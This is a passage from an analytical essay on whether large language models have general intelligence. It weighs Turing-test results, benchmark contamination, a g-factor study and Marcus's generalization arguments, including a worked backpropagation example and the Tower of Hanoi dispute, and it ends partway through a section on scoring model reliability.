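When critics point to something that LLMs lack, Chen and colleagues usually describe a being that also lacks it but that we'd still call intelligent. LLMs don't have bodies, but neither does a brain in a vat, and we could recognize an alien's intelligence from its radio messages alone. LLMs don't set their own goals, but an Oracle of Delphi that answered correctly whenever someone asked wouldn't need goals of its own to count as intelligent. LLMs need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took one year.

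The philosopher Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, finds these answers hasty. He suspects that Chen and colleagues show only that such beings are intelligent, when the question was whether they have *general* intelligence. In his view, general intelligence may include forming new goals when the situation changes. A nurse who comes to change a dressing and finds that the patient has stopped breathing will try to revive the patient instead. An AI agent can also change its plans partway through a job, so the remaining disagreement is about whether general intelligence requires being able to start a job by itself.

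Another problem with the oracle example is that we're inclined to call the oracle intelligent because it always answers correctly, whereas LLMs make mistakes. Chen and colleagues reply that people have false memories and biases too, and often state them confidently. That's true, and it shows that making errors doesn't rule out general intelligence, but it leaves open how many errors would.

The chess example applies only to skill at chess. If general intelligence includes the ability to pick up new skills, as Goertzel thought, then a person who needs ten years to learn what others learn in one has less of it, even if she ends up playing just as well. Chen and colleagues measure what a system can do after training, whereas the critics who complain about slow learning ask how readily it could learn something else.

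### A five-minute conversation

For the lowest tier, the essay's authors could cite an experiment at their own university. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports on the three-player version of the game that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. (This is Benjamin Bergen, not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the essay.) An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two witnesses at once, a person and a machine. Both try to convince the interrogator that they're human, and the interrogator has to decide which one is.

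Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds of up to five minutes each. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes. Jones and Bergen also told some of the machines to adopt the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and mostly answers in fewer than five words. They included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check whether the interrogators were just guessing.

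| Machine | Chosen as the human by students | By Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges guessing at random would have picked each machine as the human about 50% of the time. They picked GPT-4.5 over the real human almost three times out of four when it used the persona, but usually picked the human when it didn't.

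It's doubtful that this has much to do with intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The persona instructions told the model that it didn't have "expansive world knowledge" and shouldn't pretend to. This was good advice. A machine can lose this game by knowing too much, since interrogators who took ignorance as a sign of humanity were right more often than most. Jones and Bergen themselves call the game a test of humanlikeness and not a direct test of intelligence.

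Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that a machine can pass such tests through conversational tricks and the gullibility of the judges. They mention Eugene Goostman, an earlier chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, and the laconic 19-year-old is an uncomfortably similar character. Jones and Bergen answer that tricks can't fully explain a pass, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person. That answer helps less than they suggest, because a sloppy machine can beat a polite person if the interrogator expects an AI to be polite and correct. Some interrogators who chose ELIZA reasoned this way, including one who didn't think an AI would be so rude. Still, bad manners seem to help only so much, since ELIZA won only 23% of its games.

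Marcus and his co-authors win this exchange, I think it's fair to say, but they don't gain much by it.

The Turing test supports only the lowest tier of the essay's evidence, adequate conversation, and it is obvious without an experiment that LLMs can hold a conversation. Refuting the Turing test evidence does not affect the evidence in the expert tier.

### Teaching to the test

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue against the expert tier that high benchmark scores are not enough and that developers can often inflate them. One way is through contamination, where training data collected from much of the public internet includes test questions and answers. A model may recall those answers instead of working them out. Developers can also train a model on questions that closely resemble those in the benchmark.

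Suppose a model taking a 100-question test remembers the answers to 40 questions and can work out half of the rest. It scores 70, but it would score only 50 on a new test of the same difficulty. Outsiders can rarely correct for this, because they don't know what was in the model's training data. Marcus and Davis complained in 2023 that nobody could interpret GPT-4's results on law exams without knowing how many such exams it had trained on.

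Agüera y Arcas and Norvig conceded much of this at the time. They wrote that when a person passes a well-made law exam, we assume she can also do a range of related things, but that a model's training may fit the exam's questions too narrowly for us to assume the same of the model.

This concession weakens the argument of Chen and colleagues, who say that we credit people with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence" than LLMs have already given. We do, with good reason. A teenager who drives well for 40 minutes gets a licence because examiners know from long experience what else people who can do that can do. She will brake if a child runs after a ball, even if no child appeared during the test. A self-driving car that completed the same route would need far more testing, because it might lack the other skills that a person who drove it well would have. Fairness requires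 holding people and machines to the same standard, but we can ask for more evidence that a machine meets it.

The charge of gaming has limits too. Quattrociocchi and colleagues don't estimate how much of any score gaming explains. Contamination can't explain success on olympiad problems, which are new every year, or on open problems in mathematics, which have no published solution to leak. Those successes may still come from a narrow range of skills.

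*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) goes further and argues that benchmark gains aren't evidence that a system meets the requirements of general intelligence, because the available benchmarks don't test all of them. But tests of some of the requirements can still provide evidence. A patient who gets negative results on six of the ten tests for a disease may still have it, but she has more reason to be hopeful than before. Quattrociocchi and colleagues put the point better when they say that a general intelligence would presumably do well on benchmarks, but that doing well doesn't prove general intelligence.

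### Pigeons and plastic fruit

Their more ambitious argument is against inferring intelligence from behaviour, since very different processes can produce the same behaviour. They accuse people like Chen of repeating the mistake of behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied behaviour without referring to what goes on in the mind. Their example is a 1964 experiment in which Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons went on to sort pictures they had never seen, as a person would, but nobody concludes that they could reason flexibly about people.

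The pigeon example is a good one, but it doesn't support everything that Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude from it. They say that similar behaviour "provides no insight" into whether a system has abilities such as error correction or reliable generalization. But we know from the pigeons' behaviour that they couldn't reason flexibly, because there are so many other things they can't do. If a pigeon could also describe the people in the photographs, guess their ages and explain its mistakes, we would have some reason to think it could reason flexibly. The pigeons fail the essay's requirement of breadth, so the experiment is a reason to test widely. Reliable generalization is also something a system does, so the way to test for it is to give the system new cases.

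The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also on Daily Nous, describes a hypothetical look-up table, enormous enough to list a sensible reply to every possible conversation. It would pass any typed test, but only the people who wrote it would be intelligent, not the table itself.

Maudlin is right that behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence, but such a lookup table couldn't exist. Using only 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^143 possible messages of 100 characters, but only about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. A system that fits in a data centre and copes with new messages must be doing something cleverer than looking them up. Maudlin replies that LLMs show that an unintelligent system with good outputs needn't be so big. That assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is what he was supposed to show.

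He makes a better argument with an analogy to apples. In a grocery we can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If we knew that many people had been making imitation apples, a glance would no longer be enough. We know that engineers built LLMs to produce humanlike text, so humanlike text from an LLM is weaker evidence of a mind than the same text from a person. Salvaggio similarly objects that it's circular to use the same tests to build a system and to evaluate it.

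How much this matters depends on the task. A plastic apple looks like an apple but won't feed anybody, and Salvaggio may be right that comforting words from a machine are similar. But a computer program that runs correctly is a real program, even if a machine wrote it. Salvaggio admits that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. The objection is therefore strong against the Turing test but weak against successes in mathematics and programming.

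Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, objects that the comparison between people and LLMs is unequal. We explain what people do by their intelligence because we don't fully understand how human minds work. He argues that we can already sufficiently explain what LLMs do by their statistical prediction of the next piece of text, so we don't need to add intelligence to the explanation.

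But this explanation leaves out most of what we'd like to know. If a model completes a proof it hasn't seen before, "it predicted the next piece of text" describes the output but not how the model found the step that makes the proof work. Vannacci would accept that a machine had AGI only if its known mechanism couldn't fully account for its behaviour, a condition no computer could ever meet. People would fail it too if neuroscientists fully explained the brain, but we wouldn't conclude that people had never been intelligent.

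### Judging the news

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also have experimental evidence that LLMs reach their answers differently. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), which Quattrociocchi co-wrote, six models read the homepages of 2,286 English-language news outlets and classified each as reliable or unreliable. Loru and colleagues compared the answers with the ratings of NewsGuard, a company whose experts assess news sites by fixed criteria. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets. They did worse on the reliable ones, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick classified about a third of these as unreliable. The models misclassified reliable outlets on the political right more often than those in the centre or on the left.

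Given only an outlet's web address, Google's Gemini scored 0.78 for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.86 when it was also given the homepage. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 with the address alone and 0.79 with the homepage. The models seem to have relied largely on what they had already learned about each outlet.

In a second experiment, 50 people in Rome with no training in fact-checking and a team of AI agents running on Gemini assessed Italian news sites using the same steps. Each chose and ranked five of six criteria, looked at a site's homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. The comparison covered 27 outlets. People and agents both put factual accuracy first. After that, the agents gave more weight to whether a site disclosed its owners, and people to manipulative language and professional writing.

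Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that the models in this study "often matched human evaluators" by different means. The models often matched the NewsGuard experts, but the agents rejected 77% of the outlets that the participants in Rome considered reliable. Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that people held back when the evidence was thin, whereas models gave confident verdicts. But the study's main text includes no measure of confidence, and the participants had to answer yes or no.

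The people's verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's, and they accepted reliable and unreliable outlets about equally often. The agents rejected all the unreliable outlets but also many good ones, and their attention to who owned an outlet is closer to what professional fact-checkers do. Loru and colleagues attribute the human choices to deliberation and the machine's to word associations, but the experiment measured which criteria each side chose, not how either side thought. It was also small, and the models are now old.

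The difference in process could still matter because it can help us predict where a system will fail. Suppose a propagandist buys a respected newspaper and keeps its name. A reader who checks the articles may notice the change, but a model that goes by reputation won't. In the discussion under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), the philosopher and law professor Brian Leiter says that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges, because they learn from written opinions and miss the unwritten reasons that often settle an appeal.

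Both examples predict failures that we can test for. If a model kept passing such tests on cases its developers hadn't prepared it for, the fact that it worked differently from us would be a poor reason to deny that it was intelligent. Marcus's argument about process is much more useful for predicting failures than for dismissing successes.

Some of the standards in the reply would also exclude people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues fault current systems for being sensitive to the wording of a prompt, but patients are more willing to have an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% death rate. The reply also requires skills to carry over between fields without special tuning, yet a good surgeon needs years of training to become a good lawyer. Other standards are fair, since nearly everyone has goals that last beyond a conversation, and most adults can get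 through a long task without somebody breaking it into steps. Like Marcus's definition, though, the reply doesn't specify how much unreliability is too much. Chen and colleagues don't appear to have published a response.

### One ability or many

Chen and colleagues point to success in many fields. These successes could come from one general ability or from many separate ones that developers have trained into the same model. Psychologists have studied a similar question in people. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a common factor, g, to explain this.

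Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for such a factor in 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, using 14 benchmarks as the tests. Among the 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 60% in typical studies of people. He also cites an earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, who found 66%. They interpreted the factor as a sign of general achievement, similar to what people get from schooling, and found little evidence of the ability to reason about new problems.

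Later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, and that alone would produce a strong common factor, so this result supports the essay less than it first appears to. Similarly, among children aged two to twelve, those with bigger feet know more words, because foot size and vocabulary both increase with age. To find out whether foot size has anything to do with vocabulary, we'd have to compare children of the same age.

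Krakauer therefore also compared models from the same period, using four benchmarks. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the common factor accounted for 92% of the variation. Among four released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering, it accounted for 64%. This may mean models were becoming more specialized, but Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to show it.

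Even a strong common factor wouldn't settle whether any of these models has general intelligence, because it describes how models differ from one another. If ten pocket calculators are identical except that some have failing batteries, the ones that do well at addition will also do well at multiplication. A single factor will explain nearly all the differences between them, though none is generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues' argument depends on the models' successes extending to tasks that nobody chose in advance, not on a common factor. In-context learning is the best sign that they do extend, but Marcus's oldest argument about neural networks is that such successes won't extend far enough.

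## Why Marcus expects neural networks to fail on unfamiliar cases

Marcus's oldest argument concerns generalization, which means performing correctly on cases that weren't in the training data. He thinks people generalize by learning rules that apply to every case of a certain kind, including cases they've never seen. He thinks neural networks mostly learn to imitate their training examples, so they do well only on cases similar to those examples. If he's right, a model could pass thousands of tests and still fail on the first problem unlike its training examples. He made this argument in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998), twenty years before OpenAI released its first GPT model.

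### Rules and variables

A variable is a placeholder, like x in algebra. "Add -ing to the verb" is a rule about a variable because it works for any verb. Marcus's example is "outgorbachev", a verb for what Boris Yeltsin did to Mikhail Gorbachev. Somebody who has never heard it can still say that Yeltsin was outgorbacheving him. A table of pairs like "walk, walking" wouldn't help, however long it was, because the new verb wouldn't be in it.

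*Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2003), a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, describes an experiment suggesting that even babies learn such rules. Marcus and three colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of three-syllable "sentences". Some babies heard the pattern ABA, as in "ga na ga" and "li ti li", and others heard ABB. The researchers then played sentences made of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", through speakers with flashing lights. The babies looked longer at the lights when a sentence broke the pattern they had been hearing. They couldn't have been remembering particular syllables, so Marcus concluded that they had learned an abstract rule, such as "the last syllable repeats the first".

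We can't tell from the babies' stares how they did it. Within a year other researchers had proposed at least nine models of the result, many of them neural networks. Marcus answered that he had never denied that a neural network could do it, but he thought the network would need some way to represent variables. His opponents were the eliminative connectionists, psychologists who hoped to explain the mind with networks that worked without representing variables.

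People don't always generalize freely either. In a study that Marcus cites, people pointed at targets with a computer mouse while researchers secretly altered the feedback at only one or two places on the screen. People corrected their aim mostly near those places, much as a neural network might.

### Copying even numbers

Marcus's best-known demonstration uses one of the simplest possible rules, copying the input. In 1998 he used ten-digit binary numbers, but four digits are enough to show what happens.

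Even numbers in binary end in 0, so a network trained to copy the eight even numbers from 0000 to 1110 gets no examples with a 1 in the last place. When given 1111, the network outputs 1110, while people in Marcus's informal tests answered 1111.

The simplest such network has four inputs and four outputs, one for each digit, and a weight on the connection from every input to every output. Each output multiplies the inputs by their weights, adds up the results together with an adjustable constant called the bias, and squeezes the total s into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). After each example, the standard training method, backpropagation, changes every weight by this amount:

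Δw_ij = η × (t_j − y_j) × y_j × (1 − y_j) × x_i

- w_ij is the weight from input i to output j, and Δw_ij is the change in it.
- η is the learning rate, a small positive number that controls the size of the change.
- t_j is the correct value for output j, and y_j is the value the network gave.
- x_i is the value of input i, either 0 or 1. For a bias, x_i is always 1.

The answer 1110 follows from this formula in four steps.

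1. The last input, x₄, is 0 in every training example. Anything times 0 is 0, so the weights leaving that input never change. They keep the small random values they started with.
2. The correct value for the last output, t₄, is also always 0. Its error term is therefore (0 − y₄) × y₄ × (1 − y₄), which is negative whenever y₄ is between 0 and 1. If y₄ is 0.5, for example, the term is −0.125. Every example thus lowers the last output's bias and its weights from any inputs that are on, which pushes the output towards 0.
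3. Each of the first three outputs sees both 0s and 1s, and the correct value always matches its own input. It learns to copy that input.
4. When 1111 comes along, the first three outputs copy their 1s. The last output gets a strong push towards 0 from everything it has learned, and only a small random nudge from the last input.

Some invented weights show the size of the effect. Suppose that after training each of the first three outputs has a bias of −5, a weight of 10 from its own input and weights of 0 from the other two trained inputs. The last output has a bias of −3 and a weight of −1 from each of the three trained inputs. All the weights from the last input are still 0.1. For the input 1111, the totals are:

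- Each of the first three outputs: −5 + 10 + 0.1 = 5.1, which the formula turns into 0.994.
- The last output: −3 − 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.1 = −5.9, which becomes 0.003.

Rounded, that's 1110.

Marcus's own networks also had hidden units between the inputs and the outputs, but these don't help. The weights from the last input to the hidden units still never change, and the last output still learns to stay at 0 whatever the hidden units do. The networks kept failing on odd numbers when he varied the number of hidden units and layers, the learning rate and the order of the examples.

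Marcus says the network hasn't made a mathematical mistake. The last digit was 0 every time, so 0 is a reasonable guess, but it isn't the one people make.

### What the derivation assumes

The result depends on each digit having its own output unit, whose weights are trained separately from those of the other units. If the network instead had a single input representing the whole number as a quantity, connected by a single weight to a single output, training on 2, 4 and 6 would bring the weight to 1, and the network would copy 15 correctly. Marcus says so himself in *The Algebraic Mind*.

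It also depends on the digits not sharing weights. If the network instead used one small copying unit for every digit, that unit would be trained on many 1s in the first three places, learn to copy them, and do the same in the fourth place. Designers of image-recognition networks have long used a version of this method so that a network that can recognize a circle in one corner of a picture can recognize it in another.

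A critic of an early draft of the 1998 paper suggested passing the digits through a single unit one at a time. Marcus agreed that this would work, but said that such a network carries out the symbolic instruction "copy each digit until there are none left" and so is not an alternative to symbols.

That was a good reply to psychologists who wanted to do without rules, but with it Marcus concedes a lot in the argument about AGI. If a neural network can carry out rules over variables, then being a neural network doesn't stop a system from generalizing as people do. The reply also makes his position hard to refute, since he can count a network's failure as evidence for it and explain a success by saying the network contained symbols. He tried to guard against this by requiring that the network's internal states match those of a reasonable symbolic procedure. Anybody can check that for a network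 with four weights, but checking it for an LLM with billions is a research project.

The last assumption is that the network has had no useful earlier training. Marcus tested this too, by first teaching a network to copy all the numbers, odd ones included, and then teaching it to reverse the digits of even numbers. It still couldn't reverse odd numbers, although copying had given it plenty of experience with a 1 in the last place. People who are told that W X H becomes H X W can easily turn S O C into C O S. But the network had learned only one earlier task, and the experiment doesn't show what a network might do after learning thousands.

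*Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) studies a similar problem, in which an algorithm learns to tell whether the two letters of a word are identical and then has to judge words made of letters it hasn't seen. Its success depends on how the letters are encoded and how it was trained. So the failure Marcus found was real, but it was specific to particular designs and training.

### From small networks to language models

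In *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018), an appraisal of the field, he applied the same argument to much larger networks. He distinguished interpolation, which fills in the gaps between known examples, from extrapolation, which goes beyond them, and said deep learning was good only at interpolation. He concluded that it would have to be combined with other techniques to reach AGI.

Marcus's evidence was strong at the time. A game-playing system that had mastered the Atari game Breakout failed when researchers moved the paddle slightly up or down or put a wall in the middle of the screen. The average accuracy of sixteen models that answered questions about a passage fell from 75% to 36% when researchers added a misleading sentence. In 2017, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found that networks trained on simple commands failed badly when they had to combine familiar parts in new ways.

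Some of the appraisal is now out of date. Marcus invented the word "schmister", meaning a sister over the age of 10 but under 21, and noted that a person who hears this definition can use the word at once. He wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning abstractions from a verbal definition. LLMs learned to do this within a few years, as the request for "equiantonyms" shows.

It's also unclear how the 1998 argument applies to an LLM at all. Marcus defined an input then as outside a network's training space if it has a feature that never appeared in training, such as a 1 in the last place. An LLM reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and practically all of them appear in its training data. Even "outgorbacheving" is split into familiar pieces. By the 1998 definition, almost anything you can type is inside the training space, so we can't use the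 derivation to predict whether the model will get it right.

Marcus could reply that a familiar token may still be new to a particular task, like the letters in S O C. But the assumption about sharing also fails for LLMs, because they are transformers, a type of network that applies the same weights at every position in a text. In 1998 Marcus trained a network on sentences like "a rose is a rose" and found that it couldn't complete "a blicket is a". In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described parts of transformers, called induction heads, that find the previous occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it, even in strings of random tokens. Given "a blicket is a", an induction head would find the first "a" and copy "blicket".

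Marcus's claims about LLMs are therefore looser than what he showed about small networks. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, he writes that neural networks can generalize within their training distribution, the range of cases that resemble their training data, but that "their generalizations tend to break down outside that distribution". In an interview with Hoffmann, *Not on the Best Path*, he describes this as the difference between approximating a function and learning it. These claims are about what usually happens, so a derivation can't establish them without evidence from tests of LLMs.

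Marcus found support for this expectation in an earlier Apple study, which he discusses in *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*. Changing the names in a problem could alter a model's results by about 10%, and adding irrelevant information could also cause errors. The models in that study are now old, and a much bigger dispute followed in 2025.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. You have to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and eight need 255. The same method works for any number of disks.

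In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used this puzzle and three others to test reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to write out long workings before they answer. The researchers could make each puzzle harder without changing its rules. They tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The models had to list every move themselves and couldn't run a program.

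Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, but the models' accuracy collapsed to nearly zero with about eight. They also began to write shorter workings as the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of room left. When Shojaee and colleagues included the solution method in the prompt, so that a model only had to follow it, accuracy still collapsed at about the same size.

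This last result matters most for Marcus's argument. A person who knows the method for eight disks knows it for nine, because the number of disks is a variable in the rule. Shojaee and colleagues cite *The Algebraic Mind* here and call for more research into how well the models handle symbols. Marcus called the paper "pretty devastating to LLMs" and said that it amplified what he'd been saying since 1998.

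The critics found one plain mistake in another of the puzzles, River Crossing. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues had given the models versions with six or more pairs and a boat that held three people. Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that these versions have no solution, so the researchers had marked models down for not solving them.

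In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus dismissed Lawsen's comment as "an error-ridden joke". The AI model Claude Opus wrote most of the comment, and Marcus reports that it was meant as a joke. But it was right that some of the boat puzzles were impossible, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those from a later version of their paper. They write there that the puzzle's dynamics "shift considerably" with six pairs, and add that most models had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

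Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the River Crossing test with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used only solvable puzzles. The model reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat that held four, which required up to 200 correct moves, so the length of the answer was clearly not enough to make it fail. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where far fewer sequences of moves work.

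### Room to answer

The other main objection was that the models had run out of space to write their answers. Lawsen estimates that each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about 10 tokens. A model that can write 64,000 tokens therefore has room for the 4,095 moves that 12 disks need, but not for the 8,191 that 13 need. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped all puzzles with more than 12 disks.

The token limit can't explain failures on the eight-disk puzzle, which needs only about 2,550 tokens. Marcus makes the same point in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, and Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit. Lawsen suggests instead that the models choose to stop, and quotes one model's explanation that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Some models may have done so, but Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move with eight disks typically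 came after about 40 moves, and a decision to stop wouldn't explain a wrong move.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and letting it continue from where it had stopped. It still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to struggle with four. They usually followed the rules but looped without finishing.

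Lawsen also does a calculation that deserves more attention than it got. A long answer is right only if every part of it is right, so even a small error rate will ruin most long answers. Applied to moves, it gives these chances of solving the whole puzzle:

| Disks | Moves | If 99% of moves are right | If 99.9% of moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
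| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

The model's skill at each move stays the same throughout the 99% column, even though the column looks like a collapse. Similarly, a typist who gets 99 out of 100 words right will almost never produce a perfect page of 500 words, even if she types as accurately at the end of the page as at the start.

Still, a steady error rate doesn't fit all the results. Marcus says Claude scored somewhat below 80% with seven disks and could hardly ever solve the puzzle with eight. At a steady error rate, a score of 80% with seven disks would fall only to about 64% with eight, and 60% would fall to 36%. Claude also went wrong within 50 moves with 12 disks but got past 100 moves with 10. It seems to have become worse at individual moves as the puzzle grew, which shouldn't happen to someone following a rule.

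### What the puzzle tests

Marcus admits in his first post that many people can't solve the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks either, but replies that we invented computers to do such things for us, and that AGI should combine human adaptability with a machine's reliability. This is his calculator standard again, which is stricter than his 2022 definition. *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, makes a related complaint, that people were treating a failure to carry out every step as an inability to reason.

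A more serious problem for Marcus is that the Tower of Hanoi is familiar. It's one of the best-known puzzles in computer science, and he says himself that programs for solving it are all over the web. A model that fails at a famous puzzle because the answer is long is unreliable, but we learn little from that failure about how it handles unfamiliar cases.

The comparison between puzzles is better evidence. Claude could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but not River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had probably seen few of them. This is just what Marcus would predict, but River Crossing also offers more choices at each step, so we can't be sure which difference mattered.

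Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. Such a program is a clear example of a rule over a variable. Marcus counts the result as a success for combining neural networks with symbols, which a later section discusses, and adds that a model can download the right code without understanding it. He has a point, because a model may have memorized the code, as a student might memorize a famous proof. We'd learn more from a new puzzle, whose solution the models couldn't have memorized.

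### Networks that learned a rule

Lake and Baroni, whose earlier results Marcus had used in his appraisal, published the most direct reply to the 1998 argument in *Nature* in 2023, "Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network". They invented a small language in which words like "dax" and "wif" stood for coloured circles, and words like "fep" stood for operations such as repeating a circle three times. Twenty-five people studied 14 examples, then tried to work out what new combinations meant, and got about 81% right.

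Lake and Baroni then trained an ordinary transformer, with no symbolic parts, on a long series of small puzzles of this kind. The words changed meaning from one puzzle to the next, so "dax" might mean red in one and blue in another. The network could therefore succeed only by working out each word's meaning from that puzzle's examples and combining the meanings. On new puzzles it did about as well as the people and tended to make the same sorts of mistakes.

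In Marcus's copying experiment, the last digit was always 0 in training, and the network learned that pattern. In Lake and Baroni's training, no word had a fixed meaning, so the network had to treat each word as a placeholder, much like a variable. Marcus had shown that practice on one other task wasn't enough to produce this, but Lake and Baroni's network learned it by practicing on thousands of suitable tasks.

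But the network failed completely on a standard test that required longer answers than those it had trained on, and Lake and Baroni acknowledged that it couldn't handle kinds of generalization it hadn't practised. Marcus could fairly say that the researchers chose in advance which kind of novelty the network would face.

Other networks have learned procedures that we can inspect. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny transformer to add numbers on a kind of clock with 113 hours, where 112 plus 2 makes 1. They trained it on about 30% of the possible sums. At first the network memorized these, but after much more training it also got nearly all the others right. The researchers examined its weights and found that it was turning each number into an angle and adding the angles, which is a correct general method for this kind of sum.

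So a neural network can do more than approximate a function from nearby examples. But all 113 numbers had appeared in the training data, and only the combinations were new. Marcus would call this interpolation, which it is under his 1998 definition.

Sean McLeish and colleagues went further in 2024. They trained transformers to add numbers of up to 20 digits, and the best reached 99% accuracy on 100-digit numbers. They labelled each digit with its place in the number and shifted the labels at random during training, so that training covered the labels needed for much longer numbers. Marcus's diagnosis was correct and pointed to this fix. Without the shifting, the network would have learned nothing about the label for the 80th digit, just as Marcus's network learned nothing about its last input, which was always 0.

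### Experiments since 2025

Researchers usually can't tell whether an LLM is extrapolating, because they can't find out what it was trained on. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University avoided this problem by training small language models from scratch. The models learned to transform strings of letters, for instance by moving every letter a fixed distance along the alphabet, and to write out their steps. They were essentially perfect on the kinds of problem they had practised and nearly always wrong on new combinations of operations. A little extra training on the new kind of problem fixed this.

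This cleanly demonstrates the tendency Marcus describes, because the researchers knew exactly what was new. But their models were tiny and had been trained on very little else. Someone who knows fifty card games will probably pick up another more easily than a child who knows only two. We can't assume that a model with far broader training would fail in the same way.

Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a small OpenAI model to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They told the model the method and asked for one move at a time, and an outside program took repeated votes on each move until one answer was far enough ahead. The result shows how much of the original failure repeated voting can remove. It isn't evidence that the model can cope with unfamiliar problems, because the researchers gave it the method and their program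 kept track of the disks.

By 2026, the most important tests of unfamiliar cases involved much stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, which was tested on ARC Prize's puzzle games. A separate section below covers those games.

### An impossibility, a tendency or a matter of training

Marcus's impossibility argument holds for the networks he described in 1998 but not for neural networks in general. Either sharing weights or training on varied tasks is enough to overcome the limit, and modern LLMs do both. Marcus also wrote in 1998 that only a system with built-in machinery for symbols could extend such rules to new cases. A transformer's shared weights are perhaps a small piece of built-in machinery, but Lake and Baroni's network inferred the rules of their small languages from examples, without having any of those rules built in.

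The claim holds as a tendency, whose strength depends on the training. A tendency supports Marcus's case less than an impossibility would, but it still matters. Suppose a company's model fails at some new kind of tax return, and the company fixes this by training it on a few hundred of them. The model can now do those returns, but the company's engineers noticed the problem and adapted to it. A general intelligence should do more of that for itself. If broader training also makes the model better at kinds of problem that weren't in the training, as Lake and Baroni's training did within limits, the engineers have given it some of the flexibility that Marcus says it lacks.

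Marcus complains that with LLMs "one is left simply having to test everything", because a model that solves the puzzle with six disks may fail by eight. The complaint is fair, and anyone who relies on a model for important work should take it seriously, but it also applies to his own predictions. If we can't tell from a model's success with six disks how it will do with eight, we certainly can't tell from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failure with eight how Astra will do on something else.

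## How reliable current systems are

We have to decide what to count before we can apply Marcus's standard of human-like reliability, because the same answers can look nearly perfect or rather poor depending on the measure.

### Four ways to score a model

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly on each try. Its average accuracy is 90%. If it gets five tries at a question, the chance that at least one answer is right is 1 − 0.1^5, or 99.999%, and the chance that all five are right is 0.9^5, or about 59%.

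Now suppose that another model always fails the same 10% of questions and always gets the rest right. Extra tries make no difference to it:

| Measure | 90% chance on every question | Always fails the same 10% |
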